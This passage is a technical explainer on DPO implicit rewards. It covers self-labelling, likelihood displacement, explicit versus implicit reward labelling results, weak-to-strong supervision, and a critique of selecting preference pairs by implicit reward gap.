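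Such labels contain no new information about what people want. As before, ideal training on them changes nothing if the reference and $\beta$ stay the same. If the current policy becomes the new reference, a second round repeats the changes from the first, which is equivalent to a single round with half the $\beta$. This assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Always labelling the higher-scoring response as chosen pushes the policy further.

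In this ideal case, self-labelling only weakens the KL penalty. This can help if the first round stopped early or used too large a $\beta$, but it strengthens the whole implicit reward, including its mistakes.

Likelihood displacement makes some of these mistakes predictable. In the earlier example, the chosen response's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05, while the total probability of all uncompared responses rose from 0.80 to 0.94. The chosen response has a log-ratio of −0.69, and each uncompared response has a log-ratio of 0.16 if their probabilities all grew by the same factor. The implicit reward therefore ranks responses that nobody compared above the one that people preferred. If the policy samples one of these uncompared responses, self-labelling may mark it as chosen. An explicit reward doesn't have this source of error, because its scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum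 to a fixed total.

Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the policy's responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Labels from | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
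|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Self-labelling added about 1 point, while the explicit reward added almost 4. Both versions used fresh responses, so fresh responses alone do not explain the larger gain. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, but it is a good reason to train an explicit reward model when the original preference pairs are available, since doing so takes one more training run and no new labels.

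Explicit rewards may also give a policy more to learn from in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns little when the rewards for different responses barely differ. In experiments by Razin and colleagues on new UltraFeedback pairs, the gap between the two responses was 1.01 standard deviations with explicit rewards and 0.81 with implicit ones. The case for explicit rewards is weaker when the subject is far from the training data, where the implicit reward was sometimes better. Developers working with such subjects should compare both on a sample of pairs from the intended use, though Zhou and Li caution that higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee a better policy.

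The implicit reward remains useful when only the trained models are available. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses it to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The method relies on contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under an aligned model than under its reference. The sum of the log-probability differences over a response is its implicit reward, up to the factor $\beta$, so text generated this way tends to score highly without extra labels. The paper reports that such text gives the stronger model better supervision.

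### Choosing which pairs to train on

Implicit rewards can also be used to shrink a preference dataset. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a public DPO model and its reference model to compute, for each pair, how far the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one. They keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, usually a tenth of the dataset, and train a different model on them.

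They tested this on four datasets, training both explicit reward models and DPO policies. Training on the selected pairs gave better results than training on pairs chosen by five other methods, and in more than 67.5% of cases it also beat training on the full dataset. Keeping 10–15% of the pairs worked best.

Qi and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that DPO gives more weight to pairs with a smaller implicit reward gap. But that weight depends on the gap under the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair. The gap under another model can at most suggest which pairs will be hard.

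A small gap can also be a sign of a wrong label. The method ranks gaps by their signed value, so it first selects the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pairs whose true rewards all differ by 2, and that people choose the worse response in about 120 of them. A selecting model with perfect rewards would give those pairs a gap of −2 and the rest a gap of 2, so the 100 pairs with the smallest gaps would all have the wrong label.

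Real datasets contain many pairs with true gaps near zero, and three of the four datasets in the experiments were synthetic, so their labels may be more consistent. The selecting model is also far from perfect. If its implicit reward relies too much on particular words, it will misrank some correctly labelled pairs in which those words are misleading, and these pairs are useful to train on. The gap alone does not distinguish them from mislabelled pairs, so anyone using the method on noisy human labels should check the pairs with the most negative gaps before training.
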